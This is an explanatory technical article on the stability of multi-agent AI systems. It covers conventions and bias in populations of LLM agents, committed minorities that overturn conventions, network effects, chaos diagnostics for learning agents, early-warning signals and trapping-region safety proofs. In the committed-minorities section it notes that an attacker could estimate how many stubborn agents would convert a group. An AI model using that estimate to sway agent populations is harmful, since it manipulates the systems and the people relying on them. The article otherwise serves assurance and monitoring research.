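More than a quarter of ten-agent populations settle on "White", but practically no thousand-agent populations do, so results from a small trial may not hold for a large population. Larger populations were more predictable for every model and word pair, whereas the learning agents in random games became less stable as the number of players grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for Llama with {short, tall} to about 10,000 for QwQ with {Black, White}. Size can also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent favours "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favour "gay".

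Above the critical size, the simulations agreed with the mean-field equation. Every population that reached consensus chose the predicted word. For Llama with {less, more}, consensus on either word is unstable, and large simulated populations remained mixed. For smaller groups, the equation predicts only one outcome although two are possible, because it leaves out chance.

The losing word may still be a stable convention in a large population. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that populations above the critical size never reach that convention from the same starting conditions. If an earlier event had already led everyone to use the word, they might keep using it.

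### Biases that single agents do not show

An earlier study, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), used live models throughout. It ran the naming game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Llama models, mostly in populations of 24 agents choosing among ten letters. Populations of all four models reached a shared convention, as did populations of up to 200 agents. Some letters won much more often than others, even with models whose individual agents showed no significant initial preference.

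The researchers traced this bias in Llama 3.1 agents choosing between only two letters, Q and M. Agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first meeting and 48.7 per cent in their second, neither significantly different from an even split, but 56.3 per cent in their third. The bias came from an asymmetry in how agents responded to particular memories, so a test of agents with empty memories could not have found it. After failing to match its partner first with M and then with Q, an agent chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. After failing with Q and then M, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time.

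A bias can also be too small to notice in one agent and still decide the outcome for a thousand. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, analyses a model in which each listener moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the word it hears, and a bias $h$ raises the log-odds that a speaker says word 1. If agents start undecided, word 1 wins with probability of about

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-Nh/\alpha}}$$

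in a population of $N$. Take $h = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. An undecided agent then says word 1 50.25 per cent of the time, and a tester would need about 160,000 samples for this bias to stand out by two standard errors. Word 1 wins 55 per cent of the time with ten agents, 88 per cent with a hundred and almost always with a thousand. In Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, groups of eight agents naming an object settled on "Dog" in some runs and "Cat" in others, while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat".

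### How a finite group leaves a stable state

The voters from the first section, who all switch to the majority choice after each round, show what the mean-field equation leaves out. Suppose they now make independent mistakes, each choosing B with probability 0.2 when A has the majority and A with probability 0.1 when B does.

In the mean-field limit, a majority for A leads to exactly 80 per cent voting A in every later round, and a majority for B to exactly 90 per cent voting B. Both states are very stable, since any small displacement vanishes in one step. But a group of five leaves the A majority whenever three or more voters make a mistake in the same round. This has a probability of 0.058, so the majority lasts 17 rounds on average. The same calculation for larger groups gives:

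| Voters | Average rounds before A loses its majority | Average rounds before B loses its majority | Long-run share of time with an A majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 117 | 13% |
| 11 | 86 | 3,400 | 2.5% |
| 21 | 1,030 | 739,000 | 0.14% |
| 51 | 1.2 million | 5 trillion | 0.00002% |

The waiting time grows exponentially with the number of voters. If voters make mistakes with probability $e$, each extra voter in a large group multiplies the wait by about $1/(2\sqrt{e(1-e)})$, which is 1.25 for A and 1.67 for B. A guarantee that a group will stay in one of these states therefore has to include a time limit and a group size. Adding voters also reduces the share of time the group spends in A in the long run, but a group that starts in A takes much longer to leave.

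Even a large population can leave a consensus that its eigenvalue indicates is stable. For Llama with {short, tall}, the preprint reports an eigenvalue of −0.07 for consensus on "short", so that consensus should be stable. Yet when Passaro and colleagues started 10,000 simulated agents there, using response tables from the same study, the agents left it without any outside push. In such a large group, chance alone is unlikely to explain this unless the consensus has a tiny basin of attraction. Perhaps agents that remember only "short" still occasionally say "tall", in which case the consensus is not exactly a fixed point and the eigenvalue test does not strictly apply.

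### Committed minorities

A few agents that never switch words can also overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues let populations start from a consensus on one word, then added committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent for Llama 2, depending on the model and on which word was already in use. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker word without any committed agents. For comparison, the researchers cite an experiment with people in which the threshold was about 25 per cent.

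De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, calculated such thresholds from measured responses. They tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini and a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Each agent saw the opinions of all the others and then chose one itself. If $m$ is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, the probability of choosing the first was close to

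$$P(m) = \tfrac12\big(1 + \tanh[\beta(m+h)]\big),$$

where $\beta$ measures conformity and $h$ measures bias. The mean-field fixed points satisfy $m = \tanh[\beta(m+h)]$. With $\beta = 2$, a majority against the agents' own bias can persist as long as $h$ is between −0.27 and 0.27. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs were in the corresponding region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini.

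Adding stubborn agents moves the fixed points until the one for the existing majority disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation, as the stag equilibrium did when exploration increased. Removing the stubborn agents does not necessarily restore the old majority. In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents converted a group of 50, which kept its new opinion after they left. On another topic, the group returned to its old opinion even after exposure to 225 stubborn agents. The measured tipping points were generally close to the predicted ones, so an operator or an attacker could estimate in advance how many stubborn agents it would take to convert a group.

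### When agents cannot all meet

The mean-field equation multiplies $x_i$ by $x_j$ because it assumes that any two agents are equally likely to meet. Passaro and colleagues dropped this assumption and placed up to 100,000 simulated agents on fixed networks. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word usually won regardless of which agents could meet. One exception was GPT-4o with {she, he}. When 10,000 agents could all meet each other, they always chose "she", but when each had only four fixed neighbours, they chose "he" 95 per cent of the time.

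Networks also changed how many committed agents it took to overturn the stronger word. The table gives the median share for 10,000 agents, with the committed agents at random positions:

| Model | Everyone can meet | Four fixed neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% |

Ignoring the network would make Phi-4 populations look more than twice as robust as they are. The committed agents' positions in the network matter even more. On a network with a few highly connected agents, the median threshold was 3 per cent when the committed agents had the most connections, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they had the fewest.

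Fixed neighbours meet repeatedly, so their memories become correlated, and the equation does not include this correlation. Llama populations never agreed on {young, old} when any two agents could meet, but always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the connections before every meeting, the populations again failed to agree.

Memory and network structure interact too. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 16 live Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on eight networks. Longer memories slowed settling in networks with short paths between agents but sped it up in more clustered networks, which often settled with several competing conventions. If agents choose their own contacts, the network becomes part of the system's state. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* reports that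 agents split into opposing camps when they chose their contacts, whereas one camp dominated on random or static networks.

Apart from the committed agents, each population in the naming-game and conformity studies consisted of copies of a single model, and the newest models date from 2025. Describing a mixed population would require a separate set of proportions for each model. The outcome would be hard to predict, because QwQ and Phi-4 populations settle on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama populations do the opposite.

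### Extrapolating from a small trial

In a statement for City St George's, University of London, Quadir quotes Andrea Baronchelli, the senior researcher on the group-size study, as saying that testing a single group size is not enough and "you have to sweep the range". For sizes that are too expensive to run, an engineer would need to measure:

- how an agent responds to every memory or message it is likely to have, using the exact deployed prompt
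- whether those responses change with group size
- the memories or opinions that agents start with
- who meets whom, and how often
- how often agents depart from an established convention
- how many agents never change their choice, and how well connected they are.

The prompt matters because rewording it can shift the measured response rates even when the group's overall behaviour stays similar, as *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) notes. How much each agent sees is easy to overlook. In the naming game an agent sees five exchanges however large the population is, but De Marzo and colleagues' agents read a list that grows with the group. Flint and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that could see the whole population stopped reaching agreement once it exceeded a certain size.

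What agents observe also affects whether an average agent can stand in for the whole group. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, finds that if all agents react to the same figure, such as the inflation rate, the error from this substitution shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of agents. If each agent sees its own noisy version and responds nonlinearly, the error eventually stops shrinking, because the average response differs from the response to the average figure. In a simulated economy based on DeepSeek's decisions, Itkin estimates that this happens at about 29 agents for decisions about whether to work, but about 25,000 for decisions about how much to spend.

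Waiting times are harder to measure, because a large group may not change state even once during a test. An engineer can instead count changes in smaller groups and extend the trend in the logarithm of the wait to larger ones. Extrapolating from the voters' waits for A with 11 and 21 members gives about 1.8 million rounds for 51 members, while the true figure is 1.2 million. The estimate is fairly good for such a long extrapolation, but it errs on the unsafe side by overstating the wait.

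## Measuring stability from recorded runs

The earlier methods need either equations or a table of how each agent responds. Developers who train several neural networks together usually have neither, but they can record what happens. Physicists have standard procedures for judging from a recorded trajectory whether a system is at rest, cycling or chaotic. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2026) applied four of these procedures to learning agents.

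### What a training run records

They write the training of agent $i$ as

$$\theta^i_{h+1} = g^i(\theta^i_h, s_h, a^i_h) + \nu_h ,$$

where $\theta^i_h$ is the agent's parameters after update $h$, $s_h$ and $a^i_h$ are the environment's states and the agent's own actions since the last update, and $g^i$ is the learning algorithm. The noise $\nu_h$ combines random exploration, chance events in the environment and random sampling of training data. The other agents' parameters do not appear in the rule, but their actions change the environment, so the learners are coupled.

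The experiments used four two-player games: Prisoner's Dilemma, matching pennies, stag hunt and Chicken. In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and both lose if neither does. The experiments also used a larger task, Simple Spread, in which three agents must each cover a different landmark without colliding. Two simple algorithms with small learning rates followed the replicator equation closely. *Independent deep Q-networks*, in which each agent trains its own neural network to estimate the value of its actions, sometimes departed from it. In matching pennies their cycles expanded, and in Chicken they drifted against the direction the equation predicts.

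In the two-player games, the recorded trace summarises each agent's policy, for example by its probability of choosing the first action. It leaves out the networks' weights and stored experience, so the agents may behave differently after two moments with the same recorded values, and the difference will look like noise.

### Four diagnostics

The simplest diagnostic is the spread of the stationary distribution. An engineer runs the system for a long time, discards the early part, and calculates the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the remaining states. Its *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is small if the system has settled. But it can also be small if the system never settles. A run that circles forever at a radius of 0.1 has a norm of only 0.007. Pooling runs can also make the norm large when every run has settled. If half the runs settle at (0, 0) and half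 at (1, 1), the pooled norm is 0.5.

To estimate the largest Lyapunov exponent, a program pairs each recorded state with the most similar state from a different part of the run. It then measures how far apart the two states are after 1, 2, 3 and more recorded steps, and averages the logarithm of the distance over all pairs at each step. The estimate is the slope of this average against time. Rudd-Jones and colleagues take a negative slope to suggest a fixed point, a slope near zero to suggest a cycle, and a positive slope to suggest chaos. The slope is a rate per recorded step, so someone who saves only every tenth update has to divide it by ten to get the rate per update.

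A *recurrence plot* has time on both axes and a dot wherever the states at the two times are closer than some threshold. A periodic run gives evenly spaced diagonal lines, because the system retraces its path every period, while pure noise gives scattered dots. Experimenters can set the threshold so that a chosen share of all pairs, such as 8 per cent, get a dot. Settled and restless runs then have the same share of dots and differ only in their pattern. Marwan (2010), in *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis*, warns against assuming that these plots work on any data.

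The *correlation dimension* $D_2$ describes the shape of the region the system visits. Let $C(r)$ be the fraction of pairs of states less than $r$ apart. For small $r$, $C(r)$ is roughly proportional to $r^{D_2}$, so the slope of $\log C(r)$ against $\log r$ gives the dimension. A limit cycle is a curve, so doubling $r$ doubles the number of neighbours and the dimension is 1. On a surface, the number of neighbours quadruples and the dimension is 2. A fixed point has dimension 0, and chaotic attractors often have a fractional dimension. If the log contains only one quantity, its values at several earlier times can serve as the missing coordinates, a technique called *delay embedding*.

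### The results and how to read them

The table gives the revised paper's values with 95 per cent confidence intervals over eight random seeds.

| Environment | Correlation dimension | Largest exponent | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.438 ± 0.042 | about 0 | 0.102 ± 0.041 |
| Matching pennies | 1.154 ± 0.075 | 0.039 ± 0.002 | 2.351 ± 0.103 |
| Stag hunt | 0.628 ± 0.050 | about 0 | 0.553 ± 0.068 |
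| Chicken | 0.760 ± 0.034 | about 0 | 0.118 ± 0.022 |
| Simple Spread | 0.441 ± 0.064 | about 0 | 0.956 ± 0.015 |

Rudd-Jones and colleagues conclude that play settles at a fixed point in Prisoner's Dilemma and cycles in matching pennies. Both conclusions are plausible, but neither follows from the numbers. By their own criteria, a fixed point should have a negative exponent and a dimension near 0, but the reported dimension of 0.438 is not very near 0. An exponent of 0.039 should indicate chaos, since it means that small differences double about every 18 steps. They also read the long diagonal bands in the recurrence plot for Prisoner's Dilemma as a regular, repeating path, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed point.

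The spreads are also hard to compare. Two agents' action probabilities cannot give a norm above 1, even if we count both of each agent's actions, so the 2.351 for matching pennies must have been computed from quantities on another scale.

Dimensions between 0 and 1 fit none of the usual categories. Noise around a fixed point should raise the estimate, since a random cloud in a plane has dimension 2. A run that moves along a curve and gradually slows could give a value in this range. So could a fractal, since the attractor of $x \to ax(1-x)$ has a dimension of about 0.5 at the value of $a$ where chaos begins. The values may also result from a flaw in the estimator. Schreiber explains in *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods* that pairs of states recorded close together in time have to be left out, since they are similar only because the system has had no time to move.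 Rudd-Jones and colleagues leave out such pairs in their formula for the exponent but not in their formula for the dimension.

The Simple Spread row is the most puzzling because Rudd-Jones and colleagues (2025) have reported the same values (0.956, about 0 and 0.441) for two different tasks and drawn a different conclusion each time. In the first version of the paper, they reported the values for Overcooked, a cooking game for two agents, and took them as evidence of a fixed point. In the revised version, they attribute the values to Simple Spread and interpret them as a *quasi-cycle*, an oscillation that noise sustains in a system that would otherwise settle. Two such different tasks are unlikely to agree to three digits, so one of the rows may be a mistake.

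The recurrence plot for Simple Spread shows a broad, fuzzy band along the main diagonal. Slow drift would also produce such a band, because states close in time would be similar and distant ones would not. *Nonlinear analysis of bivariate data with cross recurrence plots* describes this fading away from the diagonal as typical of a drifting system. The agents may still have been learning.

### Changing the discount and exploration settings

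The same diagnostics can show how a setting affects long-run behaviour. In matching pennies, Rudd-Jones and colleagues varied the *discount factor* $\gamma$, the weight an agent gives to future rewards, and the final exploration rate, the share of actions chosen at random late in training. They report that cycling faded as $\gamma$ approached 1. When the final exploration rate was zero, play settled at a fixed point. A low rate produced cycles, and a higher rate blurred them.

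The recurrence plots do not entirely agree. With 5 per cent exploration, the plot for $\gamma = 0.99$ shows a clear limit cycle, and the plot for $\gamma = 0.5$ shows a noisier quasi-cycle. The effect of $\gamma$ is also odd, because matching pennies has no changing environment. Future rewards therefore add the same amount to the value of both actions and cannot affect which is better. Any effect must come from the algorithm, perhaps because a larger $\gamma$ makes the network learn much larger values.

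The exponents in these sweeps were at most about 0.015. *Testing for Chaos in Deterministic Systems with Noise* points out that a computed exponent of 0.01 is not enough to tell whether a system is chaotic, and proposes a test whose result is close to either 0 or 1. However, the test assumes the underlying system is deterministic, and these learners are not.

### Shared noise and different seeds

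Noise can make a stable system look chaotic. Suppose an agent's parameter follows $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + \text{noise}$. Any disturbance shrinks by a tenth at each step, so the system is stable. But two nearly equal recorded states separate because different noise follows each one. The average logarithm of the distance between them rises by about 0.15 per step from step 1 to step 5, and by about 0.03 per step from step 5 to step 10. A line fitted to steps 5 to 10 would give an exponent close to the one for matching pennies.

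The nearest-neighbour method rarely gives a negative exponent in a noisy run that has reached its stationary distribution. It selects unusually close pairs, so on average their distance can only grow towards that of a random pair. Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest using a negative exponent as a training goal, but this method would rarely show that agents had reached it.

Nearby states separate differently under noise than under chaos. Schreiber accepts a slope as an exponent only if the average log distance follows a reasonably straight line over a range of distances. In a series of 2,000 intervals between human heartbeats, nearby trajectories separated quickly, but their average log distance did not follow such a line. *Chaos or Noise* proposes measuring the growth rate at several starting distances. In a chaotic system the rate levels off as the distance shrinks, whereas with noise it keeps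 rising. In the example above, two states that start a hundredth of the noise level apart are roughly a hundred times further apart after one step, and two that start a thousandth apart are roughly a thousand times further apart.

A developer who can rerun the software can do better by starting two copies with slightly different parameters and giving both the same random numbers. In the example, the noise cancels and the distance between the copies shrinks by a tenth each step, so the exponent is $\ln 0.9$, or about $-0.105$. According to Schreiber, this shared-noise exponent measures the instability of the deterministic part of the system.

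Even if two copies start with the same random seed, an extra random draw by one puts every later draw out of step, so the software should assign a random number to each decision in advance. Even then, copies whose action probabilities differ by 0.001 will choose different actions about once in a thousand decisions, and may then learn from different rewards, so the developer needs to average over many pairs of copies.

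Operators also need to know how widely outcomes vary, because deployed agents will not encounter the same noise twice. Runs with different seeds show this variation. The confidence intervals in the table also come from different seeds. The narrow intervals show that the estimates are repeatable, but they would be equally narrow if the estimator had the same bias in every run.

### How much data, and compared with what

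*Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (Bradley and Kantz, 2015) cites a suggestion that estimating a dimension $D_2$ takes more than $42^{D_2}$ data points, and more still if delay embedding has to replace missing variables. That is about 1,800 points for a dimension of 2, 74,000 for 3 and 131 million for 5. The recurrence plots by Rudd-Jones and colleagues cover roughly 14,000 updates, enough for a dimension of about 2.5. The dimensions they report are all lower, so a shortage of data is probably not the main problem, though it could be with dozens of agents. According to Schreiber, Peter Grassberger, who co-invented the method, considers the dimension unnecessary below 3, because the shape is obvious, and impossible to estimate reliably above that.

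Estimates of exponents are even less robust. Bradley and Kantz call them unstable because they depend heavily on the program's settings, the amount of noise and the length of the data. They advise repeating every analysis with different settings, and separately on the first and second halves of the data. Comparing the two halves would help show whether the agents in Simple Spread were still learning.

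A diagnostic also needs a comparison with data that lack the property being tested. The usual method is to generate *surrogates*, artificial series that share some features of the real one but are otherwise random. Schreiber and Schmitz (1996), in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*, match both the distribution of values and the power spectrum, which measures how strongly the series oscillates at each frequency. The real series passes the test if it has a higher exponent than all of 19 surrogates, which would happen 5 per cent of the time if it were no different from them. Passing does not prove chaos, because a regular nonlinear system can also pass, as can a series whose behaviour changes over time. Training runs often change in this way, because developers usually reduce exploration as training goes on.

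With a group of agents, a developer can also freeze all but one and repeat the analysis, which is at least as useful as the first comparison. If the oscillation continues, it does not depend on the agents learning from one another.

### Equations for an averaged learner

Another approach is to remove the noise before the analysis. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, assume that agents interact infinitely many times between updates, so each agent learns from exact averages. Each agent then follows the multiplicative-weights rule separately in each condition $s$ of the environment, with a quantity $\delta_{sa}$ in place of the payoff of action $a$. For *actor-critic* learners, which keep separate estimates of what to do and how good each condition is, $\delta_{sa}$ combines the average immediate reward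 with the discounted value of the next condition. For Q-learning it also includes the forgetting term from the section on chaos.

Barfuss and colleagues had an explicit learning rule, so they could calculate Lyapunov exponents from the exact Jacobian instead of looking for similar states in a log. The exact exponent can reveal instability that a recording would miss. In a version of matching pennies where a goalkeeper and a penalty taker sometimes swap roles, Q-learners with a low learning rate settled at equal probabilities after about 600 steps. Actor-critic learners with a high learning rate got stuck in a corner of the strategy space where one agent won every round. The loser could have gained by switching, but its probability of playing the losing action had reached exactly 1, where this rule can no longer change it. The exponent there was positive, even though a recording would show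 a steady system.

Another test used two games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, with agents moving between them. When agents gave enough weight to the future, pairs that started with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 learned to take turns exploiting each other, for up to 5 points each per round. Pairs that started at exactly 0.5 did not come close to this outcome, because identical agents that start with the same probabilities stay identical. The exponent for the identical pairs was positive over the same range of discount factors, which indicated that a tiny difference between the agents would matter.

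These equations leave out noise and neural networks. Barfuss and colleagues left a comparison with noisy learners to future work, and calculating long-term values exactly becomes impractical for large environments. In slides from a talk, Barfuss (2025) describes the aim as "modeling for understanding - not scaling for engineering". For assurance, the equations are most useful as a forecast to check against real runs. If the averaged learners settle and the real learners cycle, the developer knows the cause is something the averaging left out.

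### Warnings before a tipping point

The diagnostics so far describe how a system behaves under its present settings. *Early-warning signals* are meant to show that it is approaching a bifurcation. As a stable state weakens, the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Their effects accumulate, so the variance grows. Each reading also becomes more like the previous one, so the *autocorrelation* rises.

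The stag hunt from earlier sections gives a one-variable example. Suppose both agents hunt stag with the same probability $p$, and let $y$ be its log-odds. With exploration rate $T$, the smooth learning equation becomes

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = 3p - 2 - Ty ,$$

and a small displacement from equilibrium shrinks at the rate $r = T - 3p(1-p)$. If small random disturbances keep arriving, the variance of $y$ is proportional to $1/r$, and the correlation between readings a time $\tau$ apart is $e^{-r\tau}$. The stag equilibrium vanishes at $T \approx 0.321$.

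| $T$ | Probability of hunting stag | Time to halve a disturbance | Variance relative to $T = 0.25$ | Correlation between readings 5 time units apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97.6% | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| 0.30 | 93.8% | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.31 | 92.2% | 7.3 | 1.9 | 0.62 |
| 0.32 | 89.3% | 20.6 | 5.4 | 0.85 |

All three signals appear, but late. Between $T = 0.1$ and $T = 0.25$, recovery gets faster and the halving time falls from 6.9 to 3.8, so an engineer watching that range would think the system was becoming safer. Detecting the rise in correlation from 0.54 to 0.62 with reasonable confidence takes about 730 readings at each setting. If $T$ changes too fast to collect them, the agents may switch to hare before anyone has enough data. Deliberately disturbing the system and timing its recovery is quicker than waiting for natural disturbances.

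Some sudden changes give no warning of this kind. The five voters who make random mistakes can lose their majority even when no setting changes, so there is no trend to detect. On the two roads with unequal delays, the bifurcation comes from overshooting. The correlation between one day's traffic and the next is $1 - 0.21a$, which falls from $-0.05$ at $a = 5$ to $-0.89$ at $a = 9$ and reaches $-1$ at the bifurcation. A monitor that checks only for rising correlation would miss the approaching bifurcation, although the variance grows almost fivefold between $a = 5$ and $a = 9$.

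False alarms are also common. Noisier rewards raise the variance, and smoothing the data for a dashboard raises the autocorrelation. Developers often reduce the learning rate during training, which can also cause a false alarm. For example, an agent might estimate a constant average reward by moving its estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new reward. Cutting $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the correlation between successive estimates from 0.90 to 0.99 and makes recovery about ten times slower, even though no bifurcation is near. The variance falls about tenfold, so a monitor that requires both signals to rise would not raise a false alarm in this case.

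A correct warning can precede either a harmful or a beneficial change. For example, if the payoff for hunting hare is 1.5 instead of 3, agents stuck at hare recover more and more slowly as exploration approaches 0.12, then switch to stag, which gives them a higher payoff.

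## Proving that learning agents stay inside a safe region

A proof can cover every start in a region and every later step, even if the agents never settle, whereas a recorded run shows only what they did from one start with one sequence of random events. On the two unequal roads, for example, traffic is chaotic at $a = 16$, but the map sends every share of traffic between 0.24 and 0.9995 to a share between 0.25 and 0.998 the next day, so a share that starts in the first range never leaves it. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) proves that for any equilibrium share, the map has an interval that no trajectory leaves once $a$ is large enough.

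The interval from 0.24 to 0.9995 is a *trapping region*, a bounded set of states that the update rule maps into its own interior. Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023), in *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, applied this idea to groups of learners. They write the update rule as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma F(x_t),$$

where $x$ lists all the agents' strategies, $F$ gives the direction and speed at which each one changes, and $\gamma$ is the learning rate. A closed, bounded set $T$ is a trapping region if $x + \gamma F(x)$ lies in the interior of $T$ for every $x$ in $T$. One step from inside therefore ends inside, and so does every later step. If $T$ is also convex, it must contain a fixed point, although the agents may never reach it.

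### Checking the boundary

Checking every state in $T$ would take far too long. If the steps are small, however, a trajectory has to come close to the boundary before it can leave, so it is enough to check that $F$ points inwards there. When $T$ is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable, this gives two inequalities per variable:

- $F_i(x) > 0$ wherever $x_i$ is at its lower limit
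- $F_i(x) < 0$ wherever $x_i$ is at its upper limit.

Each must hold for all values of the other variables within their own limits.

The learning rate also has to be small enough. Let $m$ be the smallest size of $F_i$ on any face of the box, and $M$ the largest size of any component of $F$ anywhere in the box. Let $L$ be a *Lipschitz constant*, which means that $F$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two states. Then $F_i$ can point towards a face only at states at least $m/L$ away from it. A single step covers at most $\gamma M$, so no step can cross a face if

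$$\gamma < \frac{m}{LM}.$$

### Two learners on a square

In the simplest example, one learner adjusts $\psi$ and the other adjusts $\theta$:

$$\psi_{t+1} = \psi_t - \gamma(4\psi_t^3 + \varepsilon\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma(4\theta_t^3 - \varepsilon\psi_t).$$

The cubic terms pull each variable towards zero, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the coupling. Take the square where both variables lie between $-r$ and $r$. On the face $\psi = r$, the first learner's direction is $-4r^3 - \varepsilon\theta$. The worst case is $\theta = -r$, where it equals $-r(4r^2 - \varepsilon)$. This is negative only if

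$$\varepsilon < 4r^2,$$

and the other three faces give the same condition. The coupling must therefore be below 0.04 for $r = 0.1$ and below 0.16 for $r = 0.2$.

Czechowski and Oliehoek's first algorithm reaches such conclusions without algebra, provided it has a valid Lipschitz constant $L$. It calculates $F_i$ at the centre of a face. If the sign is wrong, it rejects the box. If the sign is right and $|F_i|$ is larger than $L$ times half the face's diameter, the sign cannot change on the face, so the face passes. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the face in half and tests each half in the same way.

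For $r = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, we can use $L = 0.15$. At the centre of the face $\psi = 0.1$, the direction is $-0.004$, but it could change by up to 0.015 between there and the ends of the face, so the first test is inconclusive. The algorithm eventually verifies the face in seven pieces, with the smallest near the corner where $\theta = -0.1$. If every face passes and the arithmetic is precise enough, this proves that the agents stay inside the region.

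The table compares the results that Czechowski and Oliehoek report with the exact margin, $4r^3 - \varepsilon r$.

| $r$ | $\varepsilon$ | Exact margin | Reported result | Reported limit on $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.003 | verified | 0.0046 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | verified | 0.0079 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.001 | verified | 0.0017 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 | verified | $10^{-17}$ |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.001 | rejected | none |
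| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.022 | verified | 0.019 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.012 | verified | 0.00046 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.002 | verified | 0.00020 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.008 | rejected | none |

All the results are right except the one for $\varepsilon = 0.04$, where the margin is exactly zero. A state at the corner $(0.1, -0.1)$ therefore stays on the face $\psi = 0.1$ instead of moving inwards, so the square is not a trapping region. By Czechowski and Oliehoek's proof, the algorithm might run forever in a case like this. The reported success probably comes from a rounding error, since standard double-precision arithmetic gives $4 \times 0.1^3 - 0.04 \times 0.1$ as about $10^{-18}$ instead of zero. The limit of $10^{-17}$ on the learning rate is also suspicious, because steps that small could not change a stored value of 0.1. Software meant to produce proofs should round every bound in the unfavourable direction,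 which would have prevented this mistake.

The other limits on $\gamma$ are valid but much lower than necessary. As long as $\gamma$ is at most $1/(12r^2)$, a larger $\psi$ always leads to a larger next $\psi$ for the same $\theta$. The next $\psi$ is therefore largest at the corner, where it equals $r - \gamma r(4r^2 - \varepsilon)$, which is below $r$. For $r = 0.1$, this proves that the square is a trapping region for every learning rate up to about 8.3, roughly a thousand times the highest limit in the table for that square.

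### Four traffic junctions

Often nobody has a formula for $F$, only a simulator. Czechowski and Oliehoek's second algorithm samples points on each face and accepts the box if $F_i$ has the right sign at all of them. The algorithm can accept a box that is not a trapping region. For example, suppose $r = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.045$, and the algorithm samples the face $\psi = 0.1$ at $\theta = -0.08$, $-0.04$, 0, 0.04 and 0.08. $F$ points inwards at all five points, but it points outwards on the part of the face below $\theta = -0.089$.

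They used the sampling method on a simulated network of four road junctions. Each junction has a 60-second cycle and learns how many seconds of green to give one direction of traffic, with the rest going to the other. Its payoff is minus the total time vehicles spend on the roads leading into it during a two-hour simulation. It compares the payoffs for two green times 0.1 seconds apart to estimate which way to adjust. The candidate region keeps all four green times between 20 and 40 seconds, so neither direction gets less than 20 seconds.

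The box has eight faces, two for each junction. Each face is three-dimensional and was sampled on a grid with five points per dimension, which gives 125 points per face and 1,000 in total. The learning dynamics pointed inwards at every point. The check took about half an hour on 32 processors, while simulating 500 learning steps took about eight hours per trajectory on one processor. The check was much more efficient in waiting time, as Czechowski and Oliehoek say, but it used about 16 processor-hours in total, as much as two trajectories.

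They conclude that every learning trajectory that starts in the box stays there. The experiment supports this but does not prove it. If the grid includes the edges of each face, some points on a face are 4.3 seconds from the nearest sample. Another of their theorems shows that the samples would prove the claim if $L$ were less than the smallest sampled $|F_i|$ divided by this distance, but they report neither $L$ nor the smallest sampled $|F_i|$. Without $L$, they also cannot show that their learning rate of $10^{-6}$ is small enough.

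A suitable $L$ may not exist. A car that just misses a green light waits for the whole red phase, so a tiny change in green time can make the total delay jump. The check also covers only one pattern of demand, in which a vehicle enters every five seconds on one route and every ten seconds on the others.

### The cost of more agents

Czechowski and Oliehoek acknowledge that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of variables, but their formula for the first algorithm understates the growth. Halving a side $k$ times produces $2^k$ pieces, so for $N$ variables the worst case grows more like $(L/2m)^{N-1}$ than the formula's $(\log(L/2m))^{N-1}$. If $L/2m$ is 100, four variables can require about a million pieces per face and ten can require $10^{18}$, whereas the formula gives only about 300 for four variables.

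They suggest that agents could be large neural networks that retrain only their last layer, which would reduce the number of variables. But a last layer usually has hundreds of weights or more, so this alone would rarely be enough. Their suggestion to use the graph of which agents affect each other is more promising, because the inequality for one agent involves only the agents that directly affect it. With 100 junctions, each affected by four neighbours, a grid with five points per variable needs 625 samples per face instead of about $10^{69}$. However, congestion can spread beyond the nearest junctions, so an engineer would have to show that more distant effects are small.

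### Proving bounds with an energy function

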